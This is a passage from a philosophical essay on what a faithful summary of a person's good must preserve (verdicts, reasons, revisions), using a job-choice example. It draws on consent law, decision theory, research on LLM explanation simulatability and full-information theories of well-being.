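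Dietrich and List call a weighing relation *separable* if adding the same properties to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. A relation that adds up fixed weights is separable, because the added properties contribute equally to both sides. A theory is holistic if its weighing relation is not separable.

Suppose that Ines is short-tempered with her father when she is tired, so that an evening with friends does her more good. When she has slept, the evening with her father is better. Let *f*, *g* and *s* be the separate weights of time with her father, time with her friends, and sleep. Her preference when tired requires

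*g* > *f*.

Her preference when rested requires

*f* + *s* > *g* + *s*, and so *f* > *g*.

Suppose a woman's friends matter more than her father when she is tired, but less when she has slept. A list that gives each reason its own fixed weight cannot capture this, however long and careful it is, because no single set of weights fits both cases.

The removal test is also unreliable under holism. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, the decision is "yes" if Z is present and X and Y are either both present or both absent. When all three are present, removing X or Y alone reverses the decision, so each looks essential, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A couple who want to live together might reason this way about moving abroad. If he goes, it matters a great deal whether she goes too, but a summary that listed "she goes" and "he goes" as two points in favour would leave out that they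 could equally well both stay.

One possible fix is to define the reasons more narrowly. "Evenings with your father when you are rested" and "evenings with your father when you are tired" can each have a fixed weight. Dietrich and List show that we can always turn a holistic theory into one that weighs properties separately if we may define properties however we like, but they warn that the result may be very artificial. In the extreme case, the only property that matters is being that particular option in that particular context, so the list of reasons just repeats the verdicts.

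The repair also makes the summary longer. Five reasons that can each be present or absent form 32 combinations, and in the worst case every combination needs its own weight. A summary can't include them all, but it can state the one or two connections that matter most, such as "Time with your father is worth much more if you are sleeping properly." So a summary that preserves the reasons in a holistic account has to preserve some of the connections between them, and an adviser who picks out the main reasons one by one will miss those connections.

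### What the law lets doctors and researchers leave out

Doctors and medical researchers have to shorten what they tell people, and the law sets tests for what they may omit. These tests show what lawmakers and judges think a person needs to know in order to choose, but because they concern consent, they don't define what makes a summary of someone's good faithful.

The US Common Rule protects people who take part in research. Its current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a consent form to begin with a "concise and focused presentation" of the key information most likely to help someone understand why she might or might not want to take part. The whole form must give enough detail but must not "merely provide lists of isolated facts". SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research with human participants, saw the rule as a chance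 to improve consent forms that mostly just followed the order of the items in the regulations.

The Common Rule's requirement is closest to the reason-preserving standard. It covers reasons on both sides and doesn't require the researcher to recommend anything, which is sensible because researchers who need volunteers are hardly neutral. It also fits Dietrich and List's division into two parts, because a reader can learn from a list of isolated facts which properties might matter, but not how they bear on her choice. It is again difficult to decide which reasons are key. *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* (2020), which reviews the templates in use at 46 medical institutions, points out that the regulations don't specify this. The University of Rochester's *Key Information and Informed Consent* describes the federal guidance on key information as a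 draft still under review.

For medical treatment, the classic American case is *Canterbury v Spence*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1972. A nineteen-year-old had become paralysed after spinal surgery. He testified that his surgeon had mentioned no hazard, and it emerged at trial that paralysis could be expected in one per cent of such operations. The court held that a doctor must disclose *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find significant, alone or as part of a cluster of risks, in deciding whether to go ahead. It did not require "full" disclosure, because doctors can't realistically discuss every remote risk and patients don't generally need them to. Doctors may also leave out dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, and any that the patient has already discovered.

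British law has a similar test, which comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery was diabetic, so there was a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor believed that most women told of this risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests, so she didn't mention it. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the lack of oxygen caused a severe injury.

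The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and risked going blind in the other. They added that whether a risk is material depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are, as well as on percentages. A doctor also doesn't meet the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't be expected to grasp.

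Both materiality tests resemble the reason-preserving standard, though they focus on reasons against a treatment and on the alternatives to it. Doctors can still give a verdict, and the UK Supreme Court expects them to explain why they think one treatment is medically preferable, once they have made sure that the patient knows the considerations for and against each. The second part of the British test also includes reasons that the patient recognises as her own. This suits the law's purpose, because the patient is entitled to decide by her own values, whereas a summary of a detailed account has to follow the weights in that account.

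Courts distinguish materiality from the removal test. A patient may consider a risk significant and still choose the operation. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, a doctor who hides a material risk has failed in his duty, but the patient can recover damages only if disclosure would have led a prudent person in the patient's position to refuse the treatment. In Mrs Montgomery's case, the UK Supreme Court considered what she herself would have done and concluded, partly from her doctor's evidence, that she would probably have chosen a caesarean. The duty to inform therefore concerns the patient's reasons, though compensation depends on whether disclosure would have changed the decision.

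A later decision, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2023), limits what patients are entitled to hear about alternatives. The court considered an argument that whether an alternative treatment is reasonable depends on the patient's own circumstances, objectives and values. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* reports that the court instead left this to professional practice, so a doctor need not discuss an alternative if a responsible body of medical opinion would support her view that it isn't reasonable. In the terms used for Ines, the profession helps to set the menu, and the materiality test applies to the options that remain on it. A patient can therefore hear every material risk of the treatments on offer without learning about another she might have preferred.

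## Keeping what the person would change on learning more

Doctors and researchers have to tell people what they need to know when they consent. But Ines will keep learning after she reads her summary, and what she learns may make C the wrong choice. A revision-preserving summary lets her see when that has happened and what to choose instead.

To state the standard exactly, let *F* be any set of learnable facts that could all be true together. V(*F*) is the verdict that the account gives once we add those facts to it. R(*F*) is the verdict that a reader of the summary reaches once she learns them. The summary is revision-preserving if

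R(*F*) = V(*F*) for every such set *F*.

One of these sets is empty. For that set, the condition requires only that the reader gets the account's present verdict, so every revision-preserving summary is also verdict-preserving. If there is nothing left to learn, the empty set is the only set, and the two standards coincide.

A reader may mistakenly keep a verdict that the account no longer supports, or abandon one that it still supports. The summary "C, unless something changes with your father" could lead her to make the second mistake. If her father moved into a flat on her street, she would have even less reason to go abroad, but she might think the change meant she should leave.

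### Two facts that would change Ines's choice

Suppose Ines might learn two things in the next few months. Her father may decide to move near the research post, which would change the scores for time with him to 1, 5 and 1. The teaching post may turn out to include night duties, which would cut its sleep score from 3 to 0.

| What Ines learns | A: nursing | B: research | C: teaching | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
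| Nothing new | 11 | 12 | 13 | C, B, A |
| Her father is moving | 6 | 17 | 10 | B, C, A |
| Teaching has night duties | 11 | 12 | 10 | B, A, C |
| Both | 6 | 17 | 7 | B, C, A |

The summary "C, unless either happens; then B" gives her the best option in all four cases, provided she knows which two facts "either" refers to. It omits every weight and most of the reasons. She could guess that her father and her sleep matter, but it doesn't mention her friends, her pay or the absorbing work that supplies 8 of the research post's 12 points. If she needs the whole ranking, the adviser has to add that nursing comes second if she learns only about the night duties.

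The three-reason summary, which described her work, her father and her sleep, also handles these two facts well. Ines could work out from it that teaching might lose its lead because of night duties. But a summary can state the main reasons correctly and still fail when a minor one changes. Suppose her closest friends are about to move away, which would cut the friends score to 0 for both nursing and teaching. The totals become 9, 12 and 11, and the research post comes out highest. The summary never mentioned friends, so it would give her no reason to switch.

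The sleep-only summary fails sooner. With night duties, its figures become 0, 1 and 0, which correctly puts the research post first, but they don't change when her father moves. So even someone who cares only about verdicts can reject this summary, as long as he cares about them in more than one possible future.

### How the cases multiply

Two yes-or-no facts give four cases, and *n* facts give up to 2ⁿ, so twenty facts can give 1,048,576 cases. A summary that listed a verdict for each case would soon be longer than the account it summarizes.

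When the weights add up, the adviser can avoid the list by telling Ines how far each fact moves the options apart or together. Teaching now leads research by 1 point. Her father's move would cut that lead by 8 points and night duties would cut it by 3, so if both happened, research would lead by 10. Ines needs one starting figure and one shift for each fact, and the same again to compare teaching with nursing. Twenty facts would take 42 numbers instead of a million verdicts. If the facts interact, as they do on a holistic view of reasons, some of the shifts will depend on what else is true.

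Most people would rather read a short list of exceptions than 42 numbers, and such a list is enough when only a few facts could change the verdict. The adviser still has to check combinations of facts. A longer commute might lower teaching's total by 0.6 points, and the loss of a small grant might lower it by another 0.6. Neither would change the verdict alone, but together they would put research ahead by 0.2. An exception can also have exceptions. If her father moved but the research turned out to be dull, with a work score of 0, the totals would be 6, 9 and 10, and teaching would be best after all.

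A strict adviser would include every combination that changes the verdict, however unlikely. A less strict one might aim to be right in most cases, but then he has to decide whether to treat all mistakes equally or give more weight to serious ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that her father will move and an independent 20 per cent chance of night duties, and the adviser has room for only one exception.

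| Summary | Chance that it picks the wrong option | Points lost when it does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, unless there are night duties; then B | 8% | 7 | 0.56 |
| C, unless your father moves; then B | 18% | 2 | 0.36 |

The first summary is wrong less often, but the second does her less harm on average because missing her father's move would be such a serious mistake. I would choose the second, since the exceptions are meant to protect her from choosing badly.

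### Predicting answers to altered questions

The closest existing test comes from research on whether language models can explain their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well a model's explanation of one answer lets a reader predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about how the model works.

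Their main measure, *precision*, is the share of altered questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer. They leave out questions for which the explanation gives the reader no basis for an expectation. A second measure, *generality*, is higher when the remaining questions are more varied.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In one case GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then denied that it was hard to find pork belly there. When the researchers made a model defend an answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, which suggests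 that the test can distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method). The raters' plausibility judgements correlated with one another at about 0.38, so disagreement among them can't account for the result. If summaries of a person's good are similar, Ines could find hers convincing and still respond wrongly to the next piece of news.

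The test can miss what a summary leaves out, because Chen and colleagues generated the altered questions from the explanation itself, so that the reader could probably answer them. A summary that mentioned only sleep would face questions about sleep and do well, and her father's move would never come up. The lack of variety in the questions would lower the summary's generality, but its precision could be perfect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which questions are used, and think that the people who use and develop a model should choose the questions they care about. For Ines, somebody should use the account to list the facts she could learn before looking at the summary.

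Readers may also predict some answers correctly without any explanation. To account for this, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people and language models predict a model's answers first without its explanation and then with it. Explanations helped both groups. Among the language models, they raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

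Some of Hong and Roth's altered questions add a fact, much as Ines might learn one. For example, "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" The stronger predictor was already right on 63 per cent of these questions without an explanation, and explanations helped it much less than they helped the weaker one. Hong and Roth attribute this to a lack of room for improvement, but the stronger predictor still had some, since it got more than a third of the answers wrong. They also describe a common mistake in which the predictor repeats the model's original answer, as Ines would if she stuck to C whatever she heard.

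*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two stages but keeps the background information fixed and changes the question. This setup is further from Ines's situation, because her question stays the same while her circumstances change.

Comparing how Ines would respond with and without an explanation helps the adviser decide what to leave out. The adviser needn't list a fact as an exception if Ines would respond to it correctly anyway. For example, Ines doesn't need to be told to reconsider teaching if the school closes. Her father's move is a harder case, because she would easily see that it favours the research post but might not realise that it does so enough to change her choice.

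Some explanations only narrow down the possibilities. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a news-summarising model that explains that a summary should include the key event. A reader who knows the next article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics can predict that the summary will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording. An adviser could do something similar when he can't fully work out a fact's effects. Saying "If your father falls ill again, it will be nursing or teaching" would at least rule out the research post in that case.

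### Learning a fact or coming to care about something else

Her father's move changes what Ines's options would be like, because she would see more of him if she went abroad and less if she stayed. Suppose instead that he stays where he is and she gradually comes to care half as much about seeing him. The scores for seeing him become 3, 0 and 2, the totals become 8, 12 and 11, and the research post ranks first again. She has changed her mind without learning anything about her options, and the revision-preserving standard doesn't require her summary to cover this kind of change.

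Carlsmith gives a clear case of learning in *On the limits of idealized values*. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. Carlsmith also describes seven other people whose views would change on reflection, but thinks Alfred is basically the only one who is straightforwardly mistaken about how to get what he already wants.

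Denny, another of the eight, is about to buy a grand piano, though he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity could be expected to save several lives. He has no new fact to learn, but he would give the money if he imagined those lives more vividly. On Sidgwick's and Railton's theories, the account already assumes vivid imagination, so if Ines changed her mind after really picturing a night shift, she would be coming to agree with the account, which would not need revising.

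It can be hard to say which kind of change has taken place. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knew this might refuse to read it because he sees it as a kind of brainwashing. If he did read it, though, he would believe afterward that he saw things more clearly.

Shemmer describes a fully informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The converted self would like the actual person to convert too, but the actual person reasonably sees no cause to. Shemmer proposes that an ideal advisor should give only advice that the advisor could in principle justify to the person, or at least to someone the person has good reason to trust. Otherwise, Shemmer argues, it is an imposition and not advice.

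To decide which changes to cover, the adviser could use a stricter version of this test and ask whether he can justify the new verdict to Ines by what she cares about now. Night duties pass easily, because she already wants to sleep. The egoist novel fails, because it serves nothing an altruist now cares about. If a case is still unclear, the adviser can describe it to her and leave it off the list of exceptions.

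### Preferences that take shape in conversation

People often don't know what they want until someone shows them the options. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI shopping assistants should allow for this. A first-time hiker can't tell an assistant how deep she wants the tread on her boots if she has never heard that it matters. They divide the features of a product into three types, according to what a shopper needs before she can form a preference:

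- a *search* feature, such as price, needs only a question;
- an *experience* feature needs examples to look at;
- a *credence* feature, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, needs an explanation.

In one study, 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater each answered questions about ten features and could ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. Almost every feature was easy for some people and hard for others.

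Saracay and colleagues then had five AI models recommend products to simulated shoppers who began with few preferences. The shopper had to pick a target item from the recommendations, using only the preferences she had formed by then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. When the shopper began with few preferences, she and the model chose correctly only 27.6 per cent of the time after five rounds of conversation. This was partly because the models didn't help shoppers learn what mattered. A shopper might not recognise the right item even when it was on the list.

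Ines's adviser could make the same mistake. If he writes "C, unless the post includes residential duties" and she doesn't know that residential duties mean sleeping at the school, she may read the contract and still choose C. The exception is correct, but she can't use it without an explanation.

The study doesn't settle whether people discover their preferences or create them. Saracay and colleagues speak of "constructing" preferences, but their model gives each simulated shopper a fixed target item, and her preferences never change once formed. They acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable. In the sweater study, any written preference counted as a success, so we can't tell whether participants would have given the same answer after seeing other examples. If they wouldn't have, an adviser can't say in advance what someone will want after seeing the options, because that depends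 partly on how he presents them.

### Objections to full information

An advisor might try to avoid deciding which facts count as learnable by counting all of them. The advisor would then have to say what the person would want if they knew everything. This brings back the ideal advisor, an idea that several philosophers doubt makes sense.

Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) starts from the common thought that we could judge our options well if we had enough information about them all at once. The first of her two main objections, as Norlin (1995) sets them out, is that a person may not care what her ideal advisor wants. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how friends feel when someone freely points out their faults, but if the person herself has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order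 a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it. Shemmer notes that Rosati had doubts about this argument and allowed that the advisor could have authority if the informed viewpoint addressed the concerns that led the person to seek it.

Rosati's second objection is that nobody could compare very different lives. You can taste liquorice and peach ice cream and remain the same person with the same tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing what sort of person to become. An advisor who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that he had no character of his own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against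 the usual form of the theory.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considers an advisor who lives each possible life in turn, forgets each one before starting the next, and then remembers them all. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 explains Sobel's objections. Suddenly remembering a life may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. After experiencing the best lives, he might also decide that the actual person is so limited that she would be better off dead. Finally, a person's outlook changes over the years, so she has many ideal advisors who may disagree, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one.

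The post discusses a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It suggests simulating versions of the person who have developed from different starting points and in different ways, and letting them vote and bargain like a parliament. The post argues that the parliament avoids most of Sobel's objections when it is used to help find out what is good for someone, not to define it. An imperfect method can still be useful for finding something out. The post concedes that the parliament may not resolve the worry about being better off dead.

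Loeb argues that we should reject full-information theories. In his view, they are attractive because they seem to respect two strong intuitions, one about what motivates people and the other about what they can know, but no single theory can adequately accommodate both.

These objections do little harm to a summary that covers only a list of ordinary facts. As Norlin points out, Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept a theory that required the person to know only everything she is capable of knowing. But what is good for someone would then seem to depend on the science of her day. This is awkward for a definition of well-being, but Ines's adviser is only telling her how certain news would affect the account.

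The problem of too many voices is more serious for him, because Ines may respond to her father's move differently at thirty-five and at fifty-five. The summary should therefore include a date, and she should ask for a new one if she has changed a lot since then.

### When the answer depends on the procedure

In his later article, Sobel defends asking what an informed person would want. He argues that the purpose is to give her a more accurate understanding of what each option would be like. He compares this to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the testers try to keep the order of the flavours from affecting the results. They have people cleanse their palates between flavours, and they vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one.

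Carlsmith doubts that we could do the same for a person's whole outlook. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he suggests that getting the same information and experiences in a different order might leave a person with very different values. He thinks real life often works like this. A man might meet a woman who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, read Seneca, and make new friends who influence his politics. Nothing guarantees that a more ideal process would depend less on such accidents.

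Suppose Ines will visit both the laboratory and the school, and whichever she sees first excites her and adds 2 points to that option's score for absorbing work. If she starts with the laboratory, the totals are 11, 14 and 13, and the research post wins. If she starts with the school, they are 11, 12 and 15, and teaching wins. She learns the same facts in both cases, so V(*F*) has two values, and no summary can match both.

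A hedonist could answer that one of the two totals is wrong, because how much she would enjoy the work is a fact that doesn't depend on the order of her visits. That answer isn't available to someone who thinks that her informed wants are what make an option good for her. He has to say which order, or which way of correcting for order, gives the wants that count. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each:

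- *Pick one without consulting her attitudes.* Full information is the best candidate, but it leaves too much open. It doesn't settle how to resolve her conflicting desires, for example.
- *Pick the one she favours now.* She may be torn between several, and she may also be mistaken in her choice.
- *Pick the one she would favour after the procedure.* This is circular, and it is too easy to pass, because someone who had been brainwashed might well approve of the brainwashing.

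He allows that different procedures might agree, or at least agree on a good deal. For example, it seems unlikely that many of his own idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks.

The adviser could name the procedure he has assumed by writing, "This assumes that you visit both places twice and ignore your first impressions." That makes the verdict definite again and adds only one sentence to the summary. It also fits Carlsmith's conclusion that people can choose how much authority to give the results of different procedures. Ines can't make that choice unless she knows which procedure her summary assumes.

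An adviser who says what procedure he used and where he stopped hasn't justified either choice. Carlsmith imagines defining what is good for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, and immediately wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. The choice of procedure affects whether the account of a person's good is correct, but a summary can be faithful to the account either way.

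Ines also couldn't learn from the procedure's name alone how much depends on it. She would learn more from "Research or teaching, depending on which you see first; nursing comes last either way." The adviser has to write something like this if the account itself doesn't favour one procedure over another.

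## Whether the reasons matter when the ranking is right

Suppose that nothing Ines could still learn would change the order of her options, and that it doesn't matter which place she visits first. If she trusts the summary "C, then B, then A" and trains as a teacher, she gets every benefit described in the account, but she doesn't know why C was best. Moral philosophers have long debated a similar question, whether it matters when theories give different reasons for the same conclusions about what everyone should do.

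### Theories that agree on every verdict

On one religious view, an act is right because it accords with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. Act-consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the consequentialist makes the two theories agree by ranking every outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below every outcome in which she doesn't. Both theories then forbid lying and murder and require people to honour their parents. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* a theory. Two theories are *extensionally equivalent* if they give the same verdict on every act in every possible situation.

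James Dreier thinks the choice between such theories matters little because they are "notational variants", like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder quotes Dreier's example of two people discussing equality. One follows Rawls and says that equality doesn't make an outcome good, but does help to make it right to bring that outcome about. The other says that equality is a good feature of outcomes and therefore helps to make it right to bring them about. Dreier thinks they would soon realise that they were disagreeing only about words.

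Dreier also has a more general argument, which he takes from Philippa Foot. He has what he calls a suspicion and a hunch that people have no idea of a good outcome apart from their idea of what to choose. If so, "choose the best outcome" just means "choose what you should choose", and every theory can agree with that. Schroeder replies with a theory that Robert Nozick once considered, which tells people to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts that people can trade against each other, whereas the ban divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory can sensibly say that happiness is what makes outcomes good and that the ban is separate from how good they are.

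Douglas Portmore takes the other side. He points out that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist (who bases morality on principles that people could agree to) might all accept that the right acts are exactly those that maximise utility. They would still disagree about what makes those acts right, which Portmore thinks a moral theory is supposed to explain. His own work depends on this difference, because he wants to rewrite other theories in consequentialist form and finds the results more attractive. As Schroeder notes, a rewritten theory can't be more attractive than the original if the two are the same theory.

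Philosophers also disagree about how often equivalent theories exist. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) claims that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics have no consequentialist counterparts that give the same verdicts.

Dreier's view does not justify giving Ines only the ranking. The theories he calls equivalent agree in every possible situation, but her summary has to agree with the account only about three options as things now stand. The sleep-only summary gives the right ranking today but would give the wrong one if her father moved, so it is not a notational variant of the account. To be equivalent in Dreier's sense, a summary would have to match the account in every situation, including ones Ines will never face, which is more than even the revision-preserving standard requires.

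Dreier also cares about more than verdicts in one respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks what matters are the "active ingredients", the features that make an act one that ought to be performed, whatever a theory calls them. In Ines's account, these are her father and her sleep. An adviser could use Dreier's argument to justify calling them "goods", "reasons" or "benefits", but not to justify replacing them with something else.

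### What verdicts leave open

Dietrich and List confirm that verdicts often fail to settle the reasons behind them. One of their examples is ethical egoism, the view that each person should do whatever is best for himself. Suppose that Ann and Bob could each choose between two divisions of some benefit, one giving Ann 5 and Bob 2, the other giving Ann 3 and Bob 4. An egoist could explain what they should do in either of two ways:

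- *What matters depends on who is choosing.* When Ann chooses, Ann's welfare matters. When Bob chooses, Bob's welfare matters.
- *The same thing always matters.* Whoever is choosing, what matters is the chooser's own welfare.

Both versions imply that Ann should choose the first division and Bob the second. They also have the same implications for every other choice, so no list of verdicts could show which version an egoist holds.

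Dietrich and List prove a more general result. For any theory in their framework on which different things matter in different situations, there is another theory with exactly the same verdicts on which the same things matter in every situation. The second theory may have to use properties that depend on the situation, such as "the chooser's own welfare".

Verdicts can still rule out some explanations. For example, no theory based only on the pieces of cake themselves can explain the choices of Sen's polite dinner guest. How much verdicts rule out depends on which properties we count as possible reasons, and Dietrich and List accept that someone has to decide this before the question has a useful answer.

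They compare the problem with one that W. V. Quine raised about science, where rival theories can fit all the same observations. In the sixteenth century, for example, Tycho Brahe proposed that the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun. His system could account for the planets' apparent movements as well as Copernicus's. Instrumentalists about science, such as Bas van Fraassen, think the main point of a theory is to fit the observations, so for them it matters little which of two equally well-fitting theories we choose. Realists think at most one of the rivals is true, because theories also include claims about what nobody can observe.

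Dietrich and List say that Dreier's position parallels the instrumentalist's, and that anyone who attaches significance to reasons ought to reject it. Dreier could reply that he attaches little significance to them. The comparison clarifies what each side is committed to, but it gives someone who isn't already a realist about reasons no new argument for becoming one.

### From moral theories to one person's good

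In an account of a person's good, too, the ranking doesn't determine the reasons. Suppose Ines knows that her account scores three options on five reasons, and that every score is a whole number from 0 to 8. There are about 206 trillion possible tables of scores, and nearly 30 trillion of them give the order C, B, A. She can't tell from her summary which of these is hers. Similarly, if a fully informed Ines would always want whatever gave her the most pleasure, a hedonist and a desire theorist about well-being would rank all her options in the same order but explain the ranking differently.

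Philosophers can argue about whether two equivalent moral theories really differ and which of them is true, but there is a fact about which reasons are in the account Ines's adviser has. It lists five, and even if the account is mistaken, time with her father is one of them and scores 6 for nursing. If he tells her that the account favours teaching mainly because of sleep, he misreports it, but he wouldn't misreport any reasons by giving her a text that leaves them all out.

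Another difference favours the bare ranking. Most of the reasons in Ines's account are benefits she will get from the job whether or not anyone names them, whereas the theory that explains why a promise is binding isn't usually a benefit of keeping the promise.

### Goods that depend on motive

Perhaps some benefits come only if she acts for the right reason. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), Michael Stocker imagines that you are in hospital, bored and restless, when a friend visits. You thank him warmly, and he says that he is only doing his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but you gradually realize that he means it, and the visit no longer seems like an act of friendship.

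Something similar might be true of Ines and her father. Suppose her visits are worth only half as much to her if she makes them because a summary recommended them. Time with him then scores 3 for nursing, 0 for research and 2 for teaching. The totals become 8, 12 and 11, so the research post is now best. If Ines took "C" as an instruction to visit her father, following the advice would make it wrong.

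Choosing a job on someone's advice is different from visiting a parent on someone's advice. A woman who moves closer to her father because an adviser recommended it will probably still visit him because she loves him.

It is also unclear whether telling her the reasons would help. The account says that time with her father is good *for Ines*. If she visited him for that benefit, she would be no better a visitor than Stocker's dutiful friend. The visits are valuable because she cares about him, and merely listing them as good for her can't give her that motive.

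In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Railton discussed a related problem and argued that someone can live by a standard without thinking about it every time he acts. His "sophisticated consequentialist" can love his friends for their own sake, but would change how he lives if he came to believe that his life as a whole failed to meet the standard. Ines could similarly use the account to decide where to work and forget about it when she is with her father. A short text without scores might be easier to forget.

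The argument does succeed against some accounts. An adviser might treat "teach nearby, and visit because you want to" and "teach nearby, and visit because you ought to" as different options, and rank only the first above research. "C" would then be unfaithful because it doesn't say which of them comes first. But in that case it fails to preserve the verdict, and the adviser can correct it by including the motive in the recommended option, without giving any other reasons. If the motive isn't part of the option, a bare verdict is at worst less useful, and only to someone likely to act on it from the wrong motive.

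### Understanding and deference

Even if Ines would get every benefit without knowing the reasons, it may be better for her to act on her own understanding than on trust. Alison Hills defends a similar view about morality in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands why can follow the explanation, give it in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. A person who relies on a trustworthy adviser instead may know what to do, but she doesn't act for the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks her act lacks a kind of moral worth.

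In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch replies that people sometimes ought to defer. If you have good evidence that somebody else's moral judgement is more reliable than yours, and you follow your own anyway, you increase the risk of wronging other people. Enoch thinks you shouldn't make others bear that risk for the sake of your own moral achievement.

Both arguments are weaker when the question is what would be good for Ines herself. People don't usually earn moral credit by choosing a suitable career, so Hills's worry mostly doesn't apply if Ines simply trusts her adviser. She also bears the main risk of a bad choice, and an adult may take risks with her own life that she may not take with other people's. Enoch's argument therefore doesn't clearly rule out accepting a slightly higher chance of choosing the wrong job if she values understanding enough. Her father would have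 some grounds for complaint if he ended up seeing less of her, but a bad choice would still mostly affect her.

Ines can often trust the adviser and also understand the verdict, because he can give it to her with enough of the reasons to explain it. But including reasons doesn't guarantee understanding. If she believes only on the adviser's word that her work and her father matter most, she has deferred to him about the reasons as well as the ranking. To understand the verdict in Hills's sense, she must see how those reasons lead to C.

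A bad explanation can be worse than none. From the sleep-only summary, Ines could work out the ranking, explain it to a friend and defend it against objections. She would seem to have all the abilities that go with understanding, but she would be wrong about why C is best for her. If she were given only the ranking, she would at least know that she hadn't heard the explanation.

Understanding is therefore a good reason to give Ines more than the verdict, particularly if she wants to know why her life should take this course. But on this argument, leaving out the reasons makes "C, then B, then A" less useful, not unfaithful. She asked which option to choose, and the summary is a correct answer that isn't presented as an explanation. If she had asked why C was best, it wouldn't have answered her question, but it still would have contained nothing false about the account.

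### Predicting what a patient would choose

A person might also object that a verdict fails to respect her even though it is correct. Medical ethicists have discussed this objection in connection with computer programs that would predict what unconscious patients want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a woman of 26 who suffers a severe brain injury after her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

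In many countries, relatives in this position are supposed to decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that other people should act on the answer.

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want, so David Wendler, Annette Rid and others proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record details such as their age, gender and insurance status. A program would then use statistical patterns in the answers to predict what a particular patient would want. If most young women with a background like S's would refuse continued tube feeding, it might predict that she would too.

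Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that accurate predictions of this kind aren't enough to respect a patient's autonomy. In the strongest version of the objection, people deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account, or would have taken into account. S might have thought about her religion, her husband or her dread of hospitals. A statistic showing that most women of her age refuse tube feeding is evidence about what she would choose, but she would hardly have counted it as a reason to refuse.

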